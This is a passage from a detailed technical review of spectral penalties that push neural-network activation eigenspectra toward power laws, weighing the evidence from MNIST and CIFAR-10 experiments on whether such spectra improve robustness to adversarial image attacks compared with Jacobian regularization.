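In a network with several hidden layers, each regularized layer has its own target and V. For a convolutional layer, the group flattens the outputs of all channels into one vector and regularizes its covariance. When all layers were regularized, the spectrum of the last hidden layer followed 1/n, while those of earlier layers only moved toward it. The group suggests, but did not test, using a larger α in early layers and lowering it with depth to 1 in the last layer. Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values within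 a mini-batch, helped the single-layer networks reach 1/n sooner.

A tail that has collapsed completely adds less than β to the loss, so the total loss can be low even when the layers don't have the intended exponent. A builder should therefore plot the spectrum of every regularized layer after training.

### Stale eigenvectors

The low learning rate keeps the stored eigenvectors close to the true ones between updates. Adam usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so twenty steps at 10^(-4) move a weight by at most about 0.002. Weights in a layer with 784 input pixels typically start at around 1/√784, or 0.036, in size, so they change little within an epoch. At a learning rate of 10^(-3), the same twenty steps could move a weight by more than half its typical starting size.

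Outdated eigenvectors can only make a spectrum look flatter than it is, because the k largest diagonal entries of a covariance matrix, in any rotated basis, never add up to more than its k largest eigenvalues. The small eigenvalues are distorted most, since a slight tilt in their eigenvectors adds variance from the leading components. In a layer with an exact 1/n spectrum, for example, λ₁ = 1 and λ₁₀₀₀ = 0.001. If the stored 1,000th eigenvector has tilted by two degrees toward the first component, it picks up an extra variance of sin²(2°) = 0.0012. The apparent eigenvalue is then 0.0022, more than twice its true value, and the penalty is 2.7 even though the true eigenvalue is exactly on target.

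Training then pushes down a tail that was not too high, and the real spectrum ends up steeper than intended. A warning sign is a sawtooth pattern in the penalty, which climbs during each epoch and drops after each new decomposition. A direct test is to decompose the covariance again at the end of an epoch and compare the true eigenvalues with the diagonal entries computed using the old V. If they differ noticeably, the remedy is to lower the learning rate or decompose more often.

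Reviewers of the paper by Nassar and colleagues raised this problem before publication, and one asked for an estimate of the error at a finite learning rate. The area chair, who recommended acceptance as a borderline case, was concerned about the frozen eigenvectors and the batch size. The chair found some of the method's choices arbitrary and asked for at least some empirical justification, but didn't make it a condition of acceptance. The published paper states that the procedure is correct in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero, but it doesn't measure the error at a learning rate of 10^(-4). The spectra it plots for the single-layer network follow 1/n closely, which suggests that the error was small in that case. The evidence is weaker for the deeper networks, where the early layers missed the target spectrum for reasons that nobody has separated.

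### Batch size

Nassar and colleagues make each batch 1.5 times as large as the widest layer because smaller samples give unreliable eigenvalue estimates. Sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues apart, which makes a flat spectrum look like a decaying one. If every direction in a layer has a true variance of 1, standard random-matrix theory predicts that even a batch 1.5 times as large as the layer gives eigenvalues from about 0.03 to 3.3. If the batch is smaller than the layer, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, and each adds the full penalty of 1 without a useful gradient.

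A method that decomposes each mini-batch does need a large batch, which they call unavoidable, but their own procedure mostly doesn't, because its stored eigenvectors come from the full training set. The variance of a mini-batch along a fixed direction is an ordinary sample variance, which is unbiased at any batch size. For roughly bell-shaped activations, its relative error is √(2/B), or 3.7% for a batch of 1,500 and 10% for a batch of 200. Freezing the eigenvectors therefore makes the eigenvalue estimates less dependent on batch size, which links the area chair's two worries.

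Small batches would still cause two problems. First, the error in λ₁₀ shifts the whole target, since κ depends on λ₁₀, so all the ratios in a mini-batch are too high or too low together. Second, smaller batches mean more weight updates per epoch. At a batch size of 100, an epoch on MNIST has 600 updates, enough at a learning rate of 10^(-4) to move a weight by up to 0.06, which is more than its typical starting size. Smaller batches therefore also call for refreshing V every few dozen updates instead of once per epoch. Nobody has published a test of this variant.

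Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness*, reused the penalty on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 1,000. The layer's spectrum came close to a power law, but its fitted exponent was further from the target of 1 than they expected, even allowing for error in the fit. They did not trace the cause. Possible causes include the batch size, stale eigenvectors, and a penalty too weak to change the exponent of the images.

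### A penalty on the slope

*Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* replaces the ratios by a single exponent. It estimates α with a least-squares line on logarithmic axes, over a chosen range of ranks:

α = −Σ (log n − m)(log λ_n − q) / Σ (log n − m)²

Here m and q are the averages of log n and log λ_n over the range. The penalty is

β · |α − α_target|

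With β = 1 and a target exponent of 1, the line-fit penalty is 0.4 for a layer whose exponent is 1.4 and also for one whose exponent is 0.6. The ratio penalty for the same two layers is 0.57 and 17.6. Because the line-fit penalty is symmetric, it is better suited to comparing many target exponents. A given β also has a different strength in the two methods. The line-fit experiments used β = 0.1 and β = 1.0, and the networks trained with 1.0 reached their target exponent earlier in training.

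The line-fit penalty controls the spectrum's average slope but not its shape. In a fit over ranks 10 to 1,000, a spectrum that is flat up to rank 100 and then falls with an exponent of about 1.28 has a fitted α of 1, so its penalty is zero. The same is true of a spectrum that falls with an exponent of 2 up to rank 100 and about 0.72 after it. The two spectra distribute variance very differently, and neither follows 1/n. Under the ratio penalty, the flat stretch alone would add a term of 90 at rank 100.

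How much this matters depends on the spectra that networks produce without a penalty. Paquette and colleagues found that a straight line fits the spectra of their CIFAR-10 networks well in every layer, with an R² of at least 0.97 over ranks 11 to 200. If a spectrum is already that straight, controlling its slope may be enough. Holzhausen and colleagues, however, saw no power law in their unregularized single-hidden-layer network. Their test was stricter than looking for a straight stretch, because they also checked whether the spectrum kept its shape when they changed the layer's size. Plotting the spectrum with the fitted line is safest, because a single value of α can hide a bend.

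The paper sets the fit range to cover the straight part of the spectrum. This requires looking at the spectrum first, and the straight part can move during training. Because the gradient of log λ_n is 1/λ_n, one eigenvalue near zero inside the fit range can produce a huge gradient. To avoid this, an implementation needs to either end the range before the spectrum drops off or add a small constant to each eigenvalue.

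For its largest layer, with 2,000 units, the paper used batches of 2,500 images, also with Adam at a learning rate of 10^(-4). The formula computes eigenvalues from the batch, without stored eigenvectors, so the sampling effect applies in full. At this batch size, a layer of this width with a flat true spectrum would have sample eigenvalues from about 0.01 to 3.6. The fitted α therefore probably overstates the layer's true exponent, especially if the fit includes the last few hundred ranks.

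### Details that the formulas leave to the code

Both groups have published their code on GitHub, in repositories named power_law and spectral-representations. Anyone implementing the penalties will need it, because the formulas do not determine every step. For the ratio penalty, the main open question is whether gradients should flow through κ during backpropagation. If they do, training can reduce the penalty on a slowly decaying tail by increasing λ₁₀, which raises the entire target. If κ is treated as a constant, training can reduce that penalty only by shrinking the tail. The formula allows both versions, which can produce different networks. For a convolutional layer, it also matters whether the code flattens the activations before or after pooling, because pooling merges neighbouring outputs and so changes N.

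Other ambiguities are harmless. The code can divide the covariance by B, by B − 1 or not at all, because a common factor cancels in the ratios and leaves the slope of a fitted line unchanged.

Published descriptions of the batch size differ slightly. A reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues found no batch size in the submitted text, but read in the code that it was 1,500 to 3,500 for the fully connected networks and 6,000 for the convolutional ones. The rule in the final paper gives 1,500 for layers of 1,000 units and 3,000 for the layer of 2,000, so the reviewer's upper figure of 3,500 is somewhat larger than the rule implies.

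The existing tests of the ratio penalty also share some code. Holzhausen and colleagues modified the original implementation of the spectral regularizer, according to their code's readme, as reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms index entry *BioInspiredRobustness*. Their data and networks are independent of the original experiment, but a mistake in the original regularizer could have carried over.

### Scale and slope remain free

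Doubling every activation in a layer doubles its Jacobian but changes neither penalty. Every eigenvalue quadruples, but so do λ₁₀, κ and the target, and the slope of a fitted line stays the same. So neither penalty can limit the size of the Jacobian.

Rescaling doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. If a layer's activations double, the next layer can halve its weights and leave the output unchanged. But neither penalty favors smaller weights in the next layer. Weight decay would, but Nassar and colleagues trained their deep networks without weight decay, dropout or batch normalization to isolate the effect of the spectrum.

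Bounding a unit's output limits the scale of its activations but not how steeply they change with the input. A sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, can act almost like a switch with half of the images on each side, which gives it a variance close to 0.25. Doubling its weights and bias doubles the steepness at the midpoint but hardly changes the variance, as long as few images lie near the midpoint. If this happens in many units, the covariance matrix stays nearly the same while some images become much easier to push from one side to the other.

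The penalty may still reduce the Jacobian indirectly. Holzhausen and colleagues mapped the norm of the hidden layer's Jacobian on a random plane through one image. The norm was lower with the ratio penalty than without regularization, but higher than with weight decay or Jacobian regularization. One plane is a small sample, so this is weak evidence of some smoothing and can't establish how much. A proper comparison would cover many test images and adjust for the scale of the activations.

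The penalty also constrains only the response to training images. When Holzhausen and colleagues fed Gaussian white noise into the layer they had trained toward 1/n, the spectrum of its response was flat. The layer's response before its nonlinearity is the matrix product Wx, so a flat spectrum for white noise means that W amplifies all the input directions it responds to about equally. The power law that appeared for CIFAR-10 must therefore come largely from the images. A layer can come close to the target without learning to suppress any particular direction in pixel space.

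### The leading eigenvalues remain free

With τ = 10, the first nine eigenvalues do not enter the ratio penalty. In the example with λ₁₀ = 0.02 and a layer of 1,000 units, a perfect 1/n tail from rank 10 on has a total variance of 0.93. If the first nine eigenvalues also follow 1/n, they add 0.57, which is 38% of the layer's variance. If each of them is 10, they account for 99%. If each is 0.02, the lowest value that keeps the order, they account for 16%. The penalty is zero in all three cases, so it allows a layer to have almost all its variance in nine dimensions or to spread it over hundreds.

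In a classifier with ten classes, a layer's covariance is the sum of the covariance of the ten class means and the average covariance within the classes. Ten points span at most nine dimensions around their common mean, so the first term has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Training drives the means apart, and in a layer near the output of a well-trained network they usually differ by more than the images within a class do. The nine leading eigenvalues then mostly reflect differences between the class means, and the penalty acts on the variation within classes.

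This is a convenient coincidence of τ = 10 and ten classes. The network can separate its classes by any distance along the free components without increasing the penalty, while the tail shrinks or grows to match λ₁₀. If robustness improves, the wider separation may be part of the reason, and the spectrum from rank 10 on would not show it. Reporting the share of variance in the first nine components and the distances between class means would help distinguish the effect of class separation from that of the spectrum.

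The arrangement no longer works when the number of classes changes. With 100 classes, the class means span up to 99 dimensions, and a cut-off of τ = 10 would make the penalty act on 90 of them, so it would restrict how the network separates classes as well as how much images vary within each class. Setting τ to the number of classes would preserve the original division but would leave more of the spectrum uncontrolled.

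## The first experiments: gains on handwritten digits

Nassar and colleagues first tested the ratio penalty on MNIST with three kinds of network: a single wide hidden layer, a dense network with three hidden layers, and a small convolutional network. In all three, some version of the penalty made the network more robust than it was without regularization. In the three-layer dense network, penalizing only the last hidden layer had no effect, but penalizing every hidden layer improved robustness. Jacobian regularization protected the deeper networks better than the ratio penalty did under both attacks, without giving them a 1/n spectrum.

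### The shared protocol

Nassar and colleagues chose MNIST because networks learn it easily, even without other regularization and at the low learning rate that the penalty requires. One reviewer accepted this choice because robustness was still unsolved even on MNIST, but asked for a check on natural images. The area chair also wanted natural images, whose spectrum differs from that of digits, and suggested shrinking or subsampling CIFAR-10 if the full dataset took too much computation.

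The choice of dataset also affects how far a gain generalizes. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost black or almost white, so a network that rounds each pixel to the nearer extreme can undo most changes smaller than half the pixel range. No similar method works on photographs.

Each experiment used three random seeds, and the plots show the mean accuracy with a band of one standard deviation on either side. The group trained every penalized network at β = 1, 2 and 5. The main text shows only the best of the three, and the appendix shows all of them. A reviewer asked what "best" meant, but the final paper doesn't define it. The selection slightly favours the penalty, because the unregularized network has no β to choose. If all three values were equally good, picking the highest of the three means would raise the result by about half the standard deviation between seeds, on average. That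 is too small to create a large gap between two curves, but it could change the outcome of a close comparison. The bands are also unreliable, because with three seeds the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

For PGD, the group took 40 steps with a step size of 0.01. They plot accuracy against ε for both attacks, but in the text they report only which network was more robust, without giving the accuracy at any ε. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* gives some idea of the scale, because its experiments used similar networks. Those experiments used attacks just strong enough to cut accuracy to about half, which took ε = 0.05 for a dense network with three hidden layers and ε = 0.1 for a convolutional one.

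### One hidden layer

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalization. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely, and it was more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks than the unregularized network. Nassar and colleagues call the difference significant, though they report no statistical test. They acknowledge that the result is far below the state of the art, but stress that the network never trained on attacked images.

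Batch normalization does not seem to explain the gain. It helped the penalized network reach 1/n but did not change the robustness of the unregularized one. The unregularized baseline may still have been weak, because it was trained at a low learning rate that only the penalty required. A reviewer suspected that this low rate was why batch normalization had no effect, and proposed a stronger baseline that uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a starting learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty helps under these training conditions, but not that it beats the best ordinary training of the same network.

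The group also looked at what the hidden layer responds to. They computed the derivative of each eigenvalue λ_n with respect to the pixels of an image and displayed it as a picture, which they call a sensitivity map. If the dataset has m images, the map for image s works out as

∂λ_n/∂s = (2/m) · [v_nᵀ(x − μ)] · J(s)ᵀv_n

Here v_n is the n-th eigenvector, x is the layer's response to the image, and J(s) is the Jacobian of the layer. The last factor, J(s)ᵀv_n, is the pattern of pixel changes that moves the response fastest along component n. The number in square brackets is the response's distance from the mean along that component, and it changes only the picture's strength and sign.

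In the penalized network, the maps appeared to show features more relevant to the digits. This is suggestive, but the maps show components one at a time and omit the readout, while the damaging direction for an attack depends on how the readout combines the components. Later, in the three-layer dense network, a penalty on the last hidden layer improved the maps without improving robustness.

### A gain in the unexpected direction

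The effective dimension of a network is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. It was much higher in the penalized one-layer network than in the unregularized one. For 2,000 units whose spectrum falls exactly as 1/n^α, the effective dimension is about 880 at α = 1, 44 at α = 1.5 and 6 at α = 2. The unregularized spectrum therefore probably fell faster than 1/n, and the penalty made it fall more slowly.

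The effective dimension doesn't prove that the spectrum decays more slowly, because it also depends on the leading eigenvalues, which the penalty doesn't constrain. If the first nine eigenvalues of an exact 1/n spectrum grow tenfold and the rest stay the same, the effective dimension drops from about 880 to 69. Slower decay is still the simplest explanation, and it creates a problem for the theory behind the penalty.

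If a layer's spectrum already decays faster than 1/n, the smoothness argument implies that slowing the decay to 1/n should make the layer less smooth, or at best leave its smoothness unchanged. Under the original conjecture, the only advantage of 1/n over steeper spectra is that it preserves more detail. Neither the argument nor the conjecture implies that slower decay will make the network harder to attack.

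The spectrum of this layer may have no effect of its own. We can insert a linear map after the hidden layer that multiplies component n by a factor c_n, then divide the readout's weight on that component by c_n. This lets us choose the eigenvalues freely without changing the output for any image, including attacked images. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy under every attack but very different exponents. If the penalty improved robustness, it did so by leading training to a different overall function, and the exponent is only indirect evidence about that function.

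The gain could have come about in several ways. With slower decay, the readout can use the finer components without large weights. The network may also have separated the classes more widely along the nine free components. Or the penalty may have competed with the classification loss and kept the network from fitting the training set as closely, as many other penalties would. Training the same network with the same penalty aimed at a different exponent is the obvious way to separate this last possibility from the others. Nassar and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, so their gain can't be credited to 1/n in particular.

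Other experiments found the opposite relationship. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* found that faster spectral decay was associated with greater robustness in a one-layer MNIST network of the same width. The spectra of the adversarially trained networks that Kong and colleagues examined also decayed slightly faster than those of ordinary networks, though these networks were much larger and used natural images.

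There is little evidence that slower decay improves robustness. Schaeffer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the covariances between different units, which lowered α and so slowed the decay. They combined four strengths of this penalty, including zero, with four strengths of a Jacobian penalty, and attacked each network with 3,000 PGD images. The most robust network had a weak covariance penalty and no Jacobian penalty. But it was the best of many, and some networks with α below 1 were more robust than those with α above 1, while others were less robust. These results are better evidence that α is a poor guide to robustness than that slower decay improves it.

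### Whitening a middle layer

The theorem is about the whole map from image to final representation and places no condition on the layers in between. Nassar and colleagues point out that, taken at face value, the theorem suggests the intermediate layers don't matter as long as the last hidden layer has a 1/n spectrum. They tested this on two deeper networks.

The dense network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and then 32 output channels, and a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. Each convolutional layer used 3 × 3 filters and was followed by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

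The attacks on these networks gave the following results:

| Network | Treatment | Robustness under FGSM and PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Second hidden layer whitened | Lower than unregularized |
| Dense | Second layer whitened, last layer penalized | No better than with whitening alone |
| Dense | Last hidden layer penalized | Same as unregularized |
| Dense | All hidden layers penalized | Higher than unregularized |
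| Convolutional | Last hidden layer penalized | Higher than unregularized |
| Convolutional | All hidden layers penalized | Higher, about the same as last layer only |
| Both | Jacobian regularization | Higher than with the spectral penalty |

The whitening experiment deliberately gave the second hidden layer a flat spectrum, which is the worst case under the theory. The group replaced its activations x by

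x̃ = R⁻¹(x − μ)

where R is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix, a triangular matrix with RRᵀ = Σ. They recomputed μ and R for every mini-batch and backpropagated through both, much as in batch normalization. The dense network became more fragile under both attacks, and its sensitivity maps lost their structure.

This may be because whitening most strongly amplifies the patterns that vary least from one image to another. If an attack shifts the activations along a component with variance λ, whitening multiplies the shift by 1/√λ. An attacker can therefore exploit these low-variance patterns even if they carry little information about the digit.

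This is good evidence that flattening a layer can do harm, as the theory predicts. But it does little to show that 1/n is the right alternative, because any decaying spectrum would need less amplification than a flat one.

The group then applied the penalty to the last hidden layer of the whitened dense network, hoping to make the network more robust. The layer developed a 1/n tail, but the network was no more robust than before. This result from a trained network parallels the example of the codes f(θ) and f(mθ) on the circle, which have the same spectrum but different slopes. A network can have a 1/n spectrum in its final representation and still respond strongly to small changes in the image.

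Nassar and colleagues argue that whitening breaks the representation in a way that a later layer can't fix. This was true of the networks they trained, but it isn't mathematically necessary. Since R is invertible, the third layer's weights could exactly undo a fixed whitening matrix and restore the network that would have existed without it. Whitening kept the information, but training failed to find weights that used it safely. This failure is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a necessary condition for smoothness. It shows that correcting the final spectrum while ignoring the rest of the network may not be enough.

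Nassar and colleagues suggest that their results could also help explain the link that earlier work found between batch normalization and lower robustness. Batch normalization only partly resembles whitening, because it gives every unit the same variance but leaves the correlations between units in place. If all units in a layer rise and fall together, they still do so after batch normalization, and one eigenvalue still accounts for all the variance. In the group's own one-layer network, batch normalization didn't reduce robustness.

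### Penalizing one layer or all of them

Without whitening, penalizing the last hidden layer of the dense network made that layer's sensitivity maps look smoother but did not change the network's accuracy under attack. Nassar and colleagues conclude that a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer is not sufficient for robustness. Robustness rose when they penalized all three layers.

A larger total penalty probably doesn't explain the difference. Penalizing three layers at β = 1 gives a combined weight of 3, less than the weight of 5 that the group also tried on the last layer alone. If they chose the "best" β for robustness, none of the three values helped when only the last layer was penalized.

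It is more likely that the early layers themselves matter. An attack enters through the first layer, and the first two layers can amplify it before it reaches the third. A penalty on the third layer can change the earlier weights through backpropagation, but it doesn't directly target how the first two layers spread their variance, as a penalty on each layer does. This fits the whitening result, where the problem also came from a middle layer.

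Even so, the earlier layers of the more robust dense network did not reach the target 1/n spectrum. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalizing every layer than for any particular target in the early layers.

In the convolutional network, penalizing the last hidden layer was enough to improve robustness, and penalizing all layers brought no clear further gain. The group doesn't explain why the two architectures responded differently. One plausible reason is that convolutional layers are already constrained, because each filter covers a small patch and applies the same nine weights per input channel across the image. The first two layers of the dense network have no such limits, so a penalty would have more to correct there. In the convolutional network, only the last hidden layer is this unconstrained, which would explain why penalizing it was enough. Nobody has tested this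 explanation, for example by penalizing only the first two layers of each network.

Whether the penalty works can depend on which layers it is applied to. Someone who tried it only on the last layer of a dense network would have concluded that it was useless.

### Jacobian regularization did better

The unregularized network is an easy opponent, so the group also compared the penalty with Jacobian regularization, which needs no attacked images either. The baseline adds this term to the loss:

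(β_J/B) · Σ ‖∂L/∂s‖², summed over the B images s of a mini-batch, with β_J = 0.01

Under FGSM and PGD, both dense and convolutional networks were more robust with Jacobian regularization than with the spectral penalty on all layers. One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues wrote that the spectral penalty lagged far behind. As the attacks grew stronger, the networks with the spectral penalty eventually failed, as did the unregularized ones, while the Jacobian-regularized networks held up.

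The formula doesn't quite match its name. It penalizes the gradient of the loss L, which is a single vector for each image, whereas the full Jacobian contains the derivatives of all ten class scores. The two are related by

∂L/∂s = J(s)ᵀ(p − y)

where p holds the ten predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The difference matters once the network becomes confident. When it guesses uniformly, the squared length of p − y is 0.9. When it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the squared length is at most 0.0002, and the printed penalty is then at most 1/5,000 of the sum of squared entries of J(s). A penalty on the full Jacobian keeps its force however confident the network is.

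A network can therefore lower the penalty, as printed, either by becoming less sensitive to the pixels, which is the aim, or by making its predictions on the training images so confident that the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. The latter also weakens the signal that gradient attacks use, so the size of the baseline's lead depends on whether the attacks were adequate. The printed formula may be a mistake, and the published code would show which version the experiments used.

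With that reservation, the comparison counts against the spectral penalty as a defence. Nassar and colleagues describe the penalty as a tool for studying the effect of the spectrum and say they don't intend it for general use.

The Jacobian-regularized networks did not have 1/n spectra. A reviewer who looked at the plots thought the spectra decayed significantly faster than 1/n. If so, the networks that resisted attacks best had spectra steeper than 1/n, as the smoothness argument would suggest, while the one-layer network had apparently gained robustness from making its spectrum less steep. Both can be true if the exponent is a by-product of how a network becomes robust and not the cause.

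In the dense network's sensitivity maps, both the spectral penalty on all layers and Jacobian regularization produced smoother features that extended over more of the image. Nassar and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that robust convolutional networks rely less on fine image detail. The two penalties may therefore affect training in similar ways, even though they produce different spectra.

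### White noise

When Nassar and colleagues added random noise to the images instead of attacking them, the gap between the two methods narrowed in the dense network, and the spectral penalty outperformed Jacobian regularization in the convolutional network. The spectral penalty beat this stronger baseline only in these noise tests, which are in the paper's appendix.

White noise and adversarial attacks test different properties. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let g be its gradient with respect to the pixels. For small changes, FGSM lowers the margin by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. Noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel changes the margin randomly, with a standard deviation of about σ times the Euclidean length of g, because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the sum of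 absolute entries can be up to 28 times the length, and is about 22 times the length if the entries are normally distributed around zero.

By this estimate, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than the whole range from black to white, to have a typical effect as large as FGSM at ε = 0.05. Noise strong enough to cause many errors therefore moves an image so far that the slope at the original image no longer predicts the network's response well. Jacobian regularization controls that slope, so it has no particular advantage here. The penalty on the activation spectrum may have done better because it shapes the response over the whole dataset, but the experiments don't establish this.

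Unlike the attacks, random noise doesn't use gradients, so a network can't pass the noise test by having uninformative ones. The test therefore helps support the claim that the spectral penalty had a real effect on the convolutional network. But it can't replace an attack as a test of protection against an adversary, because an adversary chooses the worst direction and random noise almost never points that way.

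### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Nassar and colleagues state in their abstract that imposing the spectrum seen in the brain makes artificial networks more robust, and they suggest that encouraging 1/n-like spectra could benefit wide networks in general. From the comparison with Jacobian regularization, they conclude that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust, but that a network can be robust without one.

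One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues saw "a bit of a negative result" in the same experiments, because a 1/n spectrum appeared "neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial robustness". The reviewer praised the group for not massaging the results, suggested that they state this conclusion outright for the deeper networks, and asked what a 1/n spectrum is good for, if not robustness.

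The reviewer's reading fits the deeper networks better. The three-layer dense network shows that a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer isn't sufficient for robustness, since the network had one and was no more robust than the unregularized network. The whitened version also had one and was even less robust. The Jacobian-regularized networks were robust without a 1/n spectrum, so it isn't necessary either. The group draws both conclusions in separate places, so it should qualify its statement that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust by specifying which layers have that spectrum.

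The 1/n condition could be read as applying to every hidden layer. The two cases where a 1/n spectrum wasn't enough for robustness would then not be counterexamples, because the penalty in both acted only on the last layer. But the experiments can't confirm this stronger version, since the early layers of the dense network never reached 1/n even when the penalty acted on them. This version also doesn't explain the Jacobian-regularized networks.

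The reviewer who had noticed their steep spectra proposed a more direct test, raising the target exponent α above 1 to see whether robustness improved further. The group's formula already has α as a free parameter, so the experiment needed only more training runs.

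## Which exponent works best: the sweep from 0.6 to 5

In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot, Fyshe and Zylberberg trained networks toward target exponents from 0.6 to 5 and measured accuracy on clean images and under attack. Dense networks did best on both measures at exponents of about 2 to 3, well above the value reported for mice. The convolutional networks had no single best exponent.

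### The design

The MNIST networks follow the three architectures that Nassar and colleagues used. Gerum and colleagues added a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Their units use tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, whereas the one-layer network from 2020 had sigmoid units and batch normalization. They trained each network without a penalty and with the slope penalty at strengths β = 0.1 and β = 1.0.

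The main comparison uses a perturbation size, ε, that cut accuracy to roughly half. This is sensible for comparing exponents, because every network would stay near its clean accuracy under a very weak attack and fall close to zero under a very strong one. But only the two dense networks faced the same ε, so readers can directly compare accuracy under attack only between those two architectures. The paper's supplement repeats the FGSM and PGD tests at several other attack strengths.

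| Network | ε | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 2 to 3 | About 2 to 3 |
| Dense, three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | About 2 to 3 | About 2 to 3 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | No clear peak | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Low exponents | About 3 |

The paper's text mislabels one of the CIFAR-10 results as MNIST, which the table here corrects. Its abstract also states that low exponents were best for the convolutional MNIST network on both measures, but the results have no clear peak, so it is safer to conclude that the exponent made little difference to that network.

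Both datasets have 10,000 test images, which limits how finely the exponents can be ranked. The standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.24 percentage points at 94% and 0.5 points at 50%, before counting the variation between training runs. The best exponent should therefore be stated no more precisely than "about 2 to 3". Gerum and colleagues also used the test images as their validation set, so they identified the best exponents on the same images they used to report accuracy. With so many images, this should inflate the best scores only slightly.

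### A penalty that changes nothing

Gerum and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps regardless of its target by setting the target to the exponent that the network reached without a penalty. Performance did not change, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gains.

The control is weaker than it looks, because a network already at its target receives little push from the penalty. It mostly compares an unregularized network with a nearly unregularized one, so it can't rule out that any equally strong push, in any direction, would have helped. The sweep is better evidence that the direction matters, since in the dense networks the same penalty, at the same β, did worse with a target exponent of 1 than with 2 or 3.

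The sweep shows that training toward a steeper spectrum made these dense networks more robust, but the steeper spectrum itself may not be the cause. A layer's spectrum can change without changing the network's predictions, so the robustness may come from something else that changed along with the exponent.

### Weak baselines and small attacks

The one-layer network classified only 93 to 95% of clean MNIST images correctly, and a classifier with no hidden layer typically reaches about 92%. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) lists 99.84% as the best published result at the time. A model in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reached 99.53% even after training for robustness, which is 47 errors in 10,000 images, compared with 500 to 700 for the one-layer network.

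The likely cause is too little training. The learning rate is only 10^(-4), and with batches of 2,500 images, an epoch on MNIST has only 24 weight updates. A penalty could raise accuracy by helping the network learn faster, and this advantage might vanish once the networks with and without the penalty had finished learning. The best exponent for an undertrained network may therefore not be the best for a well-trained one.

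Low clean accuracy also complicates the robustness results, because images that the network misclassified before the attack still count as errors in its accuracy under attack. Suppose one network has 93% clean accuracy and 46.5% under attack, and a second has 95% and 47.5%. The second scores a point higher under attack, but both keep half of the images they originally classified correctly. Part of the dense networks' gain under attack could likewise come from higher clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain this way, because accuracy under attack was highest at an exponent that did not favour clean accuracy.

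On the other hand, the CIFAR-10 attack was small. Its ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, roughly a third of the 8/255 that researchers commonly use for this dataset. It still halved the accuracy, so the network was fragile to begin with, and an improvement at ε = 0.01 may not carry over to larger attacks. All the networks were also small compared with current image classifiers.

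### One slope for the whole spectrum

Because the slope penalty ignores bends in the spectrum, a target of 3 doesn't specify where the steep decay should occur.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compares ordinary end-to-end training with GAL, a method that trains each layer locally. The spectra followed broken power laws, with one exponent for the leading components and another for the tail. Ordinary training produced tails that decayed more slowly, which the paper links to those networks' weaker robustness. But the networks differed in their whole training method, so the slower decay may be a by-product of training rather than a cause of the weaker robustness. If the tail does affect robustness, two networks with the same fitted exponent of 3 could differ in robustness because one spectrum is steep at the head and the other in the tail.

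The fitted exponent also depends on which eigenvalue ranks are included in the fit. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point this out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, and they fit every model from the tenth eigenvalue to nine-tenths of the layer's width. Gerum and colleagues adapted the range to the straight part of the spectrum. An exponent of 2 in their sweep therefore cannot be compared directly with an exponent of 1 in mouse cortex, which was measured over a different range with a different estimator.

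Some evidence suggests that a bend in the spectrum is itself informative. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that, in language models, how well a power law fits a layer's spectrum is a better guide to the layer's quality than the exponent. That work didn't measure adversarial robustness, but it is a reason to publish the quality of the fit next to each exponent, especially in a sweep where the penalty may bend the spectrum to reach an extreme target.

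### Comparison with the smoothness argument

The best exponents for the dense networks are far from the smoothness theorem's border of 1 + 2/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Pope and colleagues estimated d with a nearest-neighbour method, which gave values of around 10 when they tested it on artificial images generated from ten free variables. Their estimates are 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used. This puts the border between 1.15 and 1.29 for MNIST and between 1.08 and 1.15 for CIFAR-10.

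The border would lie at 2 only if the images were two-dimensional, and at 3 only if they were one-dimensional. The estimates could not plausibly be wrong by that much. The results of the sweep therefore contradict the idea that the best code uses as many dimensions as smoothness allows, at least for dense networks on MNIST.

It doesn't contradict the weaker claim that steeper spectra allow smoother codes. The sums behind that claim extend easily to the exponents in the sweep. The table assumes an exact power law over 1,000 units and d = 10:

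| Exponent α | Smallest possible mean squared derivative, relative to total variance | Dimensions needed for 90% of the variance | Readout weight for component 9, relative to component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 473 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 2 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1 | 243 |

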